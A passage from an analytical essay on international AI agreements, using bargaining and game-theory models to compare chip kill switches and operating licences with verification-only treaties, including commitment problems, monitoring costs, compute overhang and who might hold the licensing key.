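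Fearon also shows that no peaceful settlement will hold if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose they are dividing something worth 1 and war costs each of them 0.1. If each has a 0.55 chance of winning when it moves first and 0.45 when it moves second, the advantage is 0.1, and many divisions would keep both at peace. If the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, each side needs a share of at least 0.55 to prefer peace, and the two shares would add up to more than 1.

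Fearon doubts that many wars start this way. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle. The same is probably true of a mutual veto, which would be most dangerous during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan.

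False alarms would add to the danger in such a quarrel, because a licence could fail to arrive either because the issuer refused it or because a cable was cut. Schelling notes that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that, for a given budget, guarding against one error generally increases the other. The *Introduction* to a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm signalled the start of a war, and an officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The *Introduction* warns that technologies that shorten decision times make people rely more on mental shortcuts. Licences that last only hours would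 leave officials little time to find out why one had not arrived.

### Fighting now instead of bargaining later

A state that fears an imminent shutdown might launch a preemptive attack to stop it. A preventive attack is meant to avert a later loss of power. Fearon points out that a preventive attack can make sense even to a state that does not expect anyone to attack it, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In his example, the Gulf War of 1991, the United States did not expect an Iraqi invasion but did not want to bargain with an Iraq that dominated the oil market. A state that had lost most of its compute might similarly expect worse terms on trade, territory or access to technology.

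Suppose two states will divide something worth 1, just once, after one state's chips are shut down. That state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now and a 0.3 chance after the shutdown. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the state.
2. After the shutdown, its rival would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war and could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting. The rival would reject any bargain that gave it less than 0.6, so the state could get at most 0.4.
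3. The state could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting later, so a rival that bargained hard might offer little more than 0.2.

The state therefore fights now. War gives the state 0.5 of the stake and the rival 0.3, and destroys the remaining 0.2, so both would get more from a peaceful 60–40 split in the state's favour. The rival would promise this split to avoid a war, but after the shutdown nobody could make it keep the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

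In this example, the state has a reason to fight only if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here that chance falls by 0.3, and the combined costs are 0.2. The table varies these numbers until the state has no reason to fight.

| Version of the example | Chance of winning now | Chance after shutdown | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Best later bargain |
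|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the state fights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Milder shutdown: tipping point | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Still milder shutdown: peace can hold | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Costlier war: tipping point | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Still costlier war: peace can hold | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

An advance transfer could also prevent war. If the rival irrevocably gave the state something worth more than 0.1 before the shutdown and later conceded the full 0.4, the state would end up with more than the 0.5 it could expect from war.

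States usually bargain over many things for many years, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extends the argument to a stake that they divide again and again. Powell assumes that war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If the states care enough about the future, a state will fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by an amount Δ such that

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the state fights when it expects a fall of more than 0.25. Powell shows that first-strike advantages also lead to war through large, rapid shifts in power, because a state that decides to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike first.

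A chip shutdown would be rapid, but its military effect might not be large. It would leave a state's army and nuclear weapons in place, so it could halve the state's chance of winning a war only if its forces depended heavily on the disabled chips. A cost of 0.1 is also far too low for a war between nuclear powers. For such states, the original example is more a warning about a possible future than a description of the present. The numbers are more worrying for a state that has no nuclear weapons or runs much of its military on licensed chips.

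Germany's fear of growing Russian power made its leaders more willing to risk a general war in 1914, but Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself.

The commitment problem may also discourage states from accepting controllable chips. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Accepting chips that another state can shut down is a similar concession, because it strengthens that state in every later negotiation. Powell, building on work by Fearon, finds that such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts power only a little. That is a reason to introduce controllable chips gradually instead of replacing a whole fleet at once.

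A threat can be expensive to live under even if nobody carries it out. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, and wondered whether the United States had a duty to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". A state under permanent threat of shutdown would have to keep paying for spare chips, backup systems and intelligence on the key-holders. If those costs were high enough, it might prefer to try to end the threat for good.

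### When giving in does not end the pressure

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that for a threat to work, the target must believe that complying will end the pressure, and that this becomes harder to believe as the coercer gets stronger. A state powerful enough to carry out its threat easily can also easily make another demand after the target complies. The paper mentions a review of fifteen prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy, which found that none fully succeeded.

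The political scientist Todd Sechser called this problem "Goliath's Curse" in 2010. As Cebul and colleagues summarise his argument, weak states often defy strong ones, even if it means fighting a war they will lose, to gain a reputation for toughness that will deter later demands. Cebul and colleagues think there is a simpler explanation, which is that a state gains nothing by giving in to the current demand if it expects more demands whatever it does.

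Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that his country could go from 20 to 70 percent compliance and still have no guarantee against an attack. Libya did receive American assurances before it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, but the United States intervened militarily against its government in 2011.

Operating licences make the problem worse because they expire. A government that gives in to a threat still needs a newly signed licence the next week, and the key-holder can repeat the threat without preparing anything new. The key-holder would find it hard to make a credible promise never to do so.

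Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans chosen to represent the national population. Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China threatened to put pressure on American forces in the area if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had made further demands.

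When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, participants were about 13 percent less willing to resist its demand, and they found its threat just as believable. When China was stronger, participants had less faith in its assurances. But strength increased belief in the threat about twice as much as it reduced faith in the assurances, so on balance participants were less willing to resist a strong China than a weak one. The experiment is good evidence that assurances matter, but it does not show that strength usually backfires.

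The result could be different for chip shutdowns. The typical participant thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater strength could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already highly believable, more power might mainly damage the assurance. A key-holder that everyone expected to carry out its threat would be in that position, and would gain more from a record of restraint than from extra leverage.

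Such a record would take time to build and might do little to reassure other countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that advanced AI will let it threaten their survival. A country's past good behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do once AI had made it far more powerful, and its leaders or their aims may change. A key-holder that had signed every licence for five years would have shown restraint, but perhaps only while it had little to gain from refusing.

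Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure what AI will make possible or what the United States intends. Reassurance then only has to make war look worse than waiting. A state that thought a shutdown unlikely, or expected to need foreign licences for only a few more years, might also accept an imperfect promise.

### How coercion can harden resistance

So far the argument has assumed that leaders respond to costs and benefits. Coercion can also make people angry. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested whether harm from a rival makes the public more willing to fight, even though it also makes the conflict look more costly. In February 2016 they gave 1,761 Americans, recruited online, a scenario about a tense dispute with China over military access to the East China Sea. Participants read one of five versions:

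- no recent incident;
- China deliberately shoots down an American plane and kills the pilot;
- a Chinese plane makes several dangerously close passes and hits an American plane on the third, killing the pilot;
- a Chinese plane makes the same passes but narrowly misses;
- an American pilot dies when his plane crashes in a storm.

Without an incident, 40 percent of participants were willing to use force to assert American claims, compared with 64 percent after the deliberate attack. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42 to 58 percent, and the share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27 to 38 percent. Telling participants that the United States was militarily stronger or weaker than China had a far smaller effect.

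Support for force was 58 percent after the collision and 46 percent after the near miss. Only chance separated the two events, and participants judged China's intentions to be about the same in both, which helps to rule out the explanation that an attack hardens opinion by revealing a rival to be more hostile than people had thought. Willingness to bear economic costs was also higher after the collision, but the differences in tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were too small to be sure of. The death in the storm had no detectable effect. People seem to become more determined when someone trying to coerce them inflicts a loss, and Dafoe and colleagues find some evidence that honour and a wish to punish are among the reasons.

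A chip shutdown would be deliberate and probably public, and Dafoe and colleagues think both features make an incident more provocative. But it would not normally kill anyone, and they find that deaths are central to most historical cases of provocation. The public might therefore react more as they would to harsh sanctions than to an attack, unless the shutdown stopped services that lives depended on. The experiment also suggests that timing would matter. People might treat a licence failure like the storm if it happened in a quiet month, but like the collision if it happened during a dispute.

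Survey participants do not decide whether to go to war, but the leaders who do may have to answer to them. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study of opinion in China, argues that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. In Powell's theory, a government may also choose a war that is bad for its country if fighting and winning would improve the government's chances of staying in power.

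Leaders can also calm a crisis. When a Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy resisted pressure to strike back and offered a deal. Dafoe and colleagues note that apologies have eased several other crises. They do not claim that provocation always outweighs the coercive effect of a threat, and their experiment cannot show when it would. A key-holder could limit the anger by making its demands in private before it stopped signing, so that the other government could give way without public humiliation.

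### Purging chips, cheating in secret or using force

Critics expect a state that feared a shutdown to respond in one of three ways: a chip purge, secret cheating or force.

In a chip purge, a state removes or replaces its foreign-controllable chips before anyone can shut them down. The state would need a large supply of other chips, or a reliable way to defeat the locks on the ones it had. It would also need time, so this response suits a government that expects trouble in several years. An unfinished purge could itself cause a shutdown, because other parties who noticed it might stop signing licences while they still had some leverage.

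The threat of shutdown makes a hidden reserve of chips more valuable, because the reserve would still work after a state's licensed chips were shut down. A state that builds one in secret can keep its licensed chips running in the meantime, but it needs unlicensed chips, a discreet supply of electricity and staff who keep quiet, and it has to evade inspectors. Even a government that had no wish to break the agreement's limits on AI might want a reserve as insurance. If inspectors found it, they could not easily tell whether it was insurance or preparation for a race.

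Force is the most dangerous response, but it is unclear what a state would attack. Destroying the key-holder's signing equipment would not restart any chips, and if it destroyed the only copies of the private key, it could make the shutdown permanent. A state might instead try to force the key-holder to resume signing, seize factories that could make unlocked chips, or destroy the rival's data centers so that both sides were equally weak. It could also use its remaining strength to take something else valuable, much as Japan seized oil-rich territory after the American embargo of 1941. In each case, its leaders would have to prefer war now to the peace they would get after the shutdown, as in the first row of the table.

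### Making a first move less attractive

Supporters of a mutual veto reply that its design can remove much of the incentive to move first. Suppose a mutual shutdown lowered the state's chance of winning in the earlier example from 0.6 to 0.55, instead of to 0.3. The drop would be well below the combined cost of war, so the state would have no reason to fight. This works only if the two sides depend about equally on their licensed chips.

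Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same reasoning, a leading AI power might benefit from ensuring that its rival can always retaliate. Schelling also finds that a side can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to surprise the other. Under a chip agreement, the parties could cap how much usage a chip may store, so that no party could stockpile licences before refusing to sign the other side's. They could also publish every renewal request, which would make a sudden rush easy to see.

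Another safeguard would be to leave each side with some compute that nobody can switch off. Schelling observes that fear of surprise attack can reverse the usual advice about disarmament. An agreement to limit missiles, for example, has to leave each side with enough to retaliate after a first strike. A protected reserve of chips would reduce the damage from a first shutdown and the fear of one. But it would also give states less to lose from a shutdown, which would weaken the threat that is supposed to keep them in the agreement.

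A slow shutdown would give governments time to check for faults, negotiate and resume signing before many chips had stopped. Powell's emphasis on rapid shifts in power also favours a slow shutdown. But slowness alone would not keep the peace in the worked example. The two states divide the stake only once, at the end, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives the same result whether it takes a day or a year. Extra time would help only if the states used it to change something, for example by paying in advance or agreeing to restore the licences.

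A slow shutdown also leaves the target strong for longer. A state whose chips shut down gradually over three months has much less reason to fear a surprise than one that could lose them within an hour, but it has three months to decide whether to fight while it still can. A shutdown within an hour would leave it little chance to use the chips in a war.

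## The case for verification without an off-switch

A protected reserve of chips would make a shutdown less frightening, but it would also mean that a state would lose less by leaving an agreement. A verification-only agreement avoids this dilemma. It depends on quick detection and on each state's freedom to respond in kind. Aarne and Petrie prefer this approach, even though the hardware they design could do much more than verify.

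Inspectors could do much of the verification without new chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the sites and could question employees and read code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip use. Chip makers' production and sales records would help them look for undeclared data centers. Rivals have accepted intrusive visits before. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

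The obvious drawback is the loss of secrecy, because each country's inspectors would see the other's research. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal much of it. If a government later expelled the inspectors, its rival could still penalize it with export controls or sabotage, even without an off-switch.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can check compliance. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want verification to give "early and reliable warning signs", where "early" means before a cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. Some tools are not ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* identifies no prototype good enough to ensure that data centers meant for running models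 are not secretly training them.

### When staying is worth more than racing

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out how early is early enough. Two major powers have an agreement, and either can secretly break it. When the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and they race until one of them wins or a catastrophe ruins both. The model has four quantities:

- The value of the agreement to each state while both keep it, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.
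- U(W), the value of winning the race, measured on the same scale.
- P(doom), the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D), the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, provided that there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The first state to break the agreement therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and that state wins it. Staying is the better choice when

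U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, staying is better as long as a defector's chance of winning, P(W|D), is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If two evenly matched states started racing at the same time, each would have a 0.5 chance of winning. To gain from cheating, a state would need a head start large enough to raise its chance from 0.5 to about 0.74, and Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would make that very unlikely.

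The value of 1.5 is a compromise. Winning might be worth 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement if states valued land and resources in proportion to the amount they held, but little more than the agreement if they mostly wanted to keep what they had. The 10 percent chance of catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher figure because the respondents were allowing for possible cooperation between states, and probably were not counting lesser disasters such as a war between great powers.

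The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.56, so a fairly small head start would make cheating worthwhile. If winning is worth 3, the limit is 0.37, and a government would break the agreement even if it thought it would probably lose.

A sufficiently dangerous race would be a bad gamble even for a state that was certain to win it. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality shows that this happens when

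P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. The two formulas agree only when winning is worth 2. When winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 0.33 instead of 0.67, so the agreement is safer than the printed formula implies. When it is worth 3, the correct threshold is 0.67 instead of 0.33, so the agreement is less safe than the formula implies. By the printed formula, a 40 percent chance of catastrophe would then make the agreement stable whatever the first mover's odds of winning, but a state that was sure to win would get 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 by leaving. The error does not affect the 0.74 limit in the main example.

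### How fast detection makes suspicion less dangerous

The inequality assumes that each state expects the other to comply. When the inequality holds, the model is a stag hunt, a game in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare alone.

The model can be extended to estimate how much suspicion an agreement could survive. Suppose, as before, that winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, so that winning is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 on average. Suppose also that a state that cheats first has a 60 percent chance of winning. Cheating first is then worth 1.35 × 0.6 = 0.81, and complying while the other state cheats is worth 1.35 × 0.4 = 0.54. If both cheat at once, each has an even chance of winning and gets 0.675. A state does better to comply unless it thinks the other is more than 58 percent likely to cheat.

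If slower detection gives the first state to cheat a 70 percent chance of winning, states that trust each other still do better by complying, since cheating is worth only 0.945. But the tipping point falls to 17 percent. With a modest delay in detection, a bad intelligence report might end an agreement that would otherwise survive serious suspicion.

### What an off-switch would add

Aarne and Petrie do not apply their model to a shutdown threat, but it extends easily to one. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 2, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, and a state that leaves first has a 0.8 chance of winning. Leaving is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, so the state leaves. If a shutdown would remove enough compute to cut its chance of winning to 0.55, leaving is worth 0.99, and the state narrowly prefers to stay.

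This assumes that a state values the agreement as much as before, even though its rival can now switch off its data centers. Suppose the state sees a one-in-ten chance that the key-holders will shut down its data centers even if it complies, and considers that as bad as losing the race. Staying is then worth 0.9, and leaving is again the better choice. The state would stay only if a shutdown after it left would reduce its chance of winning to less than 0.5.

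| Arrangement | Chance of winning after leaving first | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown threat | 0.8 | 1.44 | 1 | Leave |
| Shutdown threat, trusted key-holders | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1 | Stay, narrowly |
| Shutdown threat, distrusted key-holders | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.9 | Leave |
| No shutdown threat, but detection removes most of a secret head start | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1 | Stay, narrowly |

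*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives reasons to expect such a loss of value. It criticises Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and each gains the power to destroy much of the other's compute. It argues that leaders would be trading a "diffuse and uncertain" danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, for example, China might gain from destroying everyone's. An unstable American president might also use the power for no good reason.

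The critique adds that radar can detect a missile launch, while governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to tell them when AI development had become dangerous enough to justify destroying data centers. One of Plan A's writers replied that research transparency combined with the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on today. That may be right, but the reply compares Plan A with having no agreement and leaves out a third option, a verification-only agreement.

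Verification can also make staying less attractive. In the last row of the table, the state prefers to stay by only 0.01, so it would leave if losing secrets to inspectors lowered the value of staying by 0.02. The case against an off-switch depends on governments objecting less to foreign inspectors than to foreign control of their chips. This seems likely for most governments, though perhaps not for one whose lead depends on a few closely guarded ideas.

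An off-switch has a clearer advantage over verification alone when the withdrawing state is already ahead. Fast detection can take away only a head start gained in secret, not a lead that everyone already knew about. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, losing most of its chips might change those odds, but having its withdrawal detected within an hour would not.

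Without the threat of a shutdown, the leader needs another reason to stay. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. It would prefer the agreement if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, rather than the 10 percent assumed in the example. Otherwise, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions, which would have to make the agreement at least 8 percent more valuable to the leader. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the increase would have to be at least 44 percent, which is a lot to ask of the weaker side.

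### How much monitoring is enough

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development in more detail. In the model, monitoring costs money, and a state that catches its rival cheating has to decide whether to resume its own development. Each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival never responds, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time and restarts, both are racing again and each gets 1.0.

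If the rival has a probability q of catching the cheat in time, cheating is worth 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q). This is no more than 2.5, the value of complying, when q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Monitoring can therefore deter a government even when detection is not close to certain, because the government would lose more by being caught (1.5) than it would gain by cheating successfully (0.7).

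But with a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated despite the deterrent would succeed about two times in three. States that feared a reckless rival, or thought a single successful violation would be disastrous, would want much better monitoring.

The monitoring also has to improve over time. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months even while both sides pause, so a secret project that starts later makes faster progress. A country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause continues, even though the other country's visible position has not changed. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either side gains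 from the agreement.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this period to almost 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both sides also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research, and could verify it, the agreement would become more valuable and could last about 25 months. But a country six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring.

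Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. If the only thing that mattered were reaching the most advanced AI first, the follower would still lose, because the leader would restart on schedule and finish first.

Growth in compute is a problem for a verification-only agreement. Under a shutdown agreement, however, new chips that need licences add to what a state would lose by leaving.

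### When the victim would not respond

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a more dangerous race always makes an agreement more stable. Gan finds that extreme danger can have the opposite effect. A verification-only agreement depends on the threat that a cheated state will restart its own development, but if a race between two states would probably end in catastrophe, the cheated state might prefer to let the cheater win.

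Gan's main example has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both sides race. A victim of cheating that restarts development then recovers strategic value worth 1.2, which exceeds the 0.8 it loses to extra spending and risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 80 percent and development costs were the same, restarting would recover only 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra spending alone. The victim would keep waiting, and a rival that foresaw this could cheat without fear of a restart, however good the monitoring was.

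Safety research during the pause could make a race less dangerous, and so make the threat to retaliate in kind believable again. In a version of Gan's model where an immediate race would carry an 80 percent risk, this takes about six months, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In another version, where the risk is only 28 percent, a government would be willing to race from the start of the pause, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost at once unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Retaliation in kind seems to work best when a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that nobody would join one.

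Aarne and Petrie's model leaves this out because in it the second state always races and losing is as bad as a catastrophe. A state that sees the two outcomes as equally bad has nothing to lose by racing. Real governments would probably rather lose to a human rival than see AI destroy everyone, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

This preference also makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat who loses the race still keeps something. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, and the other numbers from the main example stay the same, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

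### Other things the model leaves out

P(doom) includes the risk of a destructive war, but neither state in the model can choose to start one. The prospect of a preventive attack could deter a government from cheating, or it could make both sides nervous enough to strike first. We can't separate these effects using a single probability of catastrophe.

The model also treats every violation alike, and the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects one. But real violations vary in severity. A government might refuse one inspection, quietly study how to fool the monitoring equipment, or train a forbidden AI model in a secret data center. Other states could answer a small breach with a small response, and the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. Discovering one secret data center, however, would make people wonder how many others there were. Aarne and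 Petrie think that how states handle such cases could largely determine whether a real agreement lasts.

Aarne and Petrie also point out that a state with a very large lead could slow down and take more care. Its chance of catastrophe would then be lower than in an even race, so a high P(doom) would not always stop it from leaving the agreement. They expect their main conclusions to hold despite these complications. The general relationships probably do, but the 0.74 figure should not be taken as a safety limit for a real treaty.

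### Escaping the rules alone

A ruleset agreement seems to remove much of this uncertainty, because the chips themselves block forbidden work. One advantage over a verification-only agreement is that the rules would still work on smuggled chips, so inspectors would not need to know who owned every chip. Aarne and Petrie think a mature system might leave most of the world's AI compute largely uninspected, although some inspections would still be needed to detect tampering.

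These advantages last only as long as the controls work on everyone. If removing the controls from a chip required careful physical work, a cheating state could free its chips only slowly, and others might notice in time. A firmware flaw could be much worse, because a state that found one might free a huge number of chips at once.

Suppose a state cheated, and its rivals took so long to lift the restrictions on their own chips that it had a 90 percent chance of winning. With the other numbers from Aarne and Petrie's main example, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.22, and staying in the agreement would no longer be the better choice. An emergency procedure that let each state lift the restrictions on its own chips would shorten the delay but would also give every state an easy way out of the agreement.

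| | Verification-only agreement | Ruleset agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A state leaves openly | Its chips can do forbidden work at once | Its chips still enforce the old rules |
| Chips go missing | They are unrestricted | They obey the rules unless someone defeats the controls |
| One state cheats successfully | Others can respond in kind once they notice | Others remain bound until they free their own chips |
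| Inspections | Essential throughout | Fewer, mainly to detect tampering |
| Most dangerous failure | Everyone races at once | One state races alone |

A state could lose its independence if a rival raced alone, and Aarne and Petrie think this risk alone might make ruleset agreements unacceptable to major powers. Verification without an off-switch also gives governments less power to abuse.

An agreement could combine the two approaches. The chips could block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, while states verified how the rest of their compute was used. This would limit what a cheat could gain from a flaw in the controls, but only if the blocked training was not enough on its own to decide the race.

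### The danger of a sudden race

The main objection to a verification-only agreement is the compute overhang, the stock of unrestricted chips its members would still have if it failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, warns in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that countries might resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they agreed to stop. AI development would then go much faster than if it had never paused.

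*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, calls this extra compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. It cites an estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating within ten years, and it puts the risk from a covert project that overtakes the agreement at about 20 percent. Both figures are personal judgements, but an agreement with even a 25 percent chance of collapse would need a plan for what to do afterwards.

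Plan A proposes destroying the compute built under the agreement if a country withdraws. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Neither could easily defend sites so close to its rival, so each would destroy its own equipment before the other could seize it. Both would keep an agreed reserve of chips that roughly preserved the earlier balance of power. A shutdown threat has a different purpose, which is to deter states from leaving.

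Aarne and Petrie note that the danger of a sudden race might help hold an agreement together. Suppose winning is worth 2 and the first state to leave has a 70 percent chance of winning. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, leaving is worth 1.26. If a large stock of unrestricted chips raises the chance of catastrophe to 30 percent, leaving is worth 0.98, and the state stays.

But an agreement can also collapse because of an election, a false accusation or a crisis over something else. The risk therefore depends on how bad the collapse would be as well as how likely it is. If a verification-only agreement had a 30 percent chance of collapsing, and the race afterwards had a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall risk would be 12 percent. An agreement that destroyed the extra compute might be more likely to collapse, at 40 percent, but lead to a slower race with only a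 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Its overall risk would be 8 percent, so it would be safer despite being less stable.

People have had a similar argument about nuclear disarmament. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) predicted that if every country gave up its bombs, perhaps a dozen would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild them and would prepare to attack one another's nuclear facilities. He thought any crisis could start a race to rearm, and "the urge to preempt would dominate" (reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, 2009). According to a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a country might indeed decide to rebuild its weapons, but the temptation to strike first probably wouldn't be irresistible.

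States that give up nuclear weapons have to rebuild them before they can use them. Under a verification-only AI agreement, the data centers would already be running, so governments would have less time to talk after a withdrawal before the race began.

States could reduce this danger without an off-switch by limiting how much compute they build. Aarne and Petrie think states could enforce a cap on total data center compute by tracking the chip supply chain, with no special hardware on the chips. In Gan's model, slower growth in compute would also give states more time to respond to cheating. But a cap would leave less compute for AI methods that are safer but less efficient, which is one reason Plan A favors letting compute keep growing during a slowdown.

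## Who would hold the key

A government might let an ally sign the operating licences for its AI chips but refuse to let a rival do so, even though the chips would be identical. Who holds the key therefore affects both how well a shutdown threat deters withdrawal and how much alarm it causes.

Engineers have mostly left others to decide who would hold the key. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible signers, but treats how they would decide as a separate subject. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include kill switches, licences that chips can renew offline, or both, but the comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out objections based on sovereignty. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that for domestic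 kill switches, too, it is still unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

Key-holders can be compared by how a state that complies with an AI agreement would expect them to act in an unrelated dispute. Such a state might fall out with the key-holder over tariffs or a disputed island. If its leaders expect the licences to keep arriving, the switch threatens them only if they leave the agreement. But if they expect the key-holder to stop signing licences until they give way, complying with the agreement doesn't protect them from a shutdown.

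### The supplier's government

The government of the country that designs the chips could take control of the key most easily, because it could make the licensing mechanism a condition of export. It would also have the most opportunities to misuse the key, because the officials who decide whether to sign next week's licences would work for the same leaders who negotiate with the buyer over trade, military bases and energy.

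Europe's experience in 2026 suggests that even allies worry about the United States holding the key. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that a brief shutoff of leading American AI models increased Europe's interest in AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) describes a series of measures by the European Union and Britain to support their own technology after the United States showed that it could use a kill switch. That shutoff affected models, which most customers reach over a network. Operating licences would extend the same dependence to hardware that European companies had bought and installed in their own buildings.

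The supplier's government may also change its rules because of events at home. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that after a scandal at Nvidia in November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a temporary rule to limit foreign countries' access to advanced chips through data centers in other countries. A foreign company renting those chips could lose access to them because of a scandal it had no part in.

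The government could pass a law that allowed it to withhold licences only from states that left the agreement. But a later legislature could repeal the law, and a buyer in a trade dispute would have no way to enforce it. Of the five possible key-holders, the government gives a state the least reason to expect restraint in an unrelated dispute.

### The chip company

A chip company would have a commercial reason to keep authorizing its customers' chips to run. If it shut down one customer's data centers over a political dispute, customers elsewhere might buy from a competitor. It would also be reluctant to shut down a large customer that left an AI agreement, because it would still want that customer's business.

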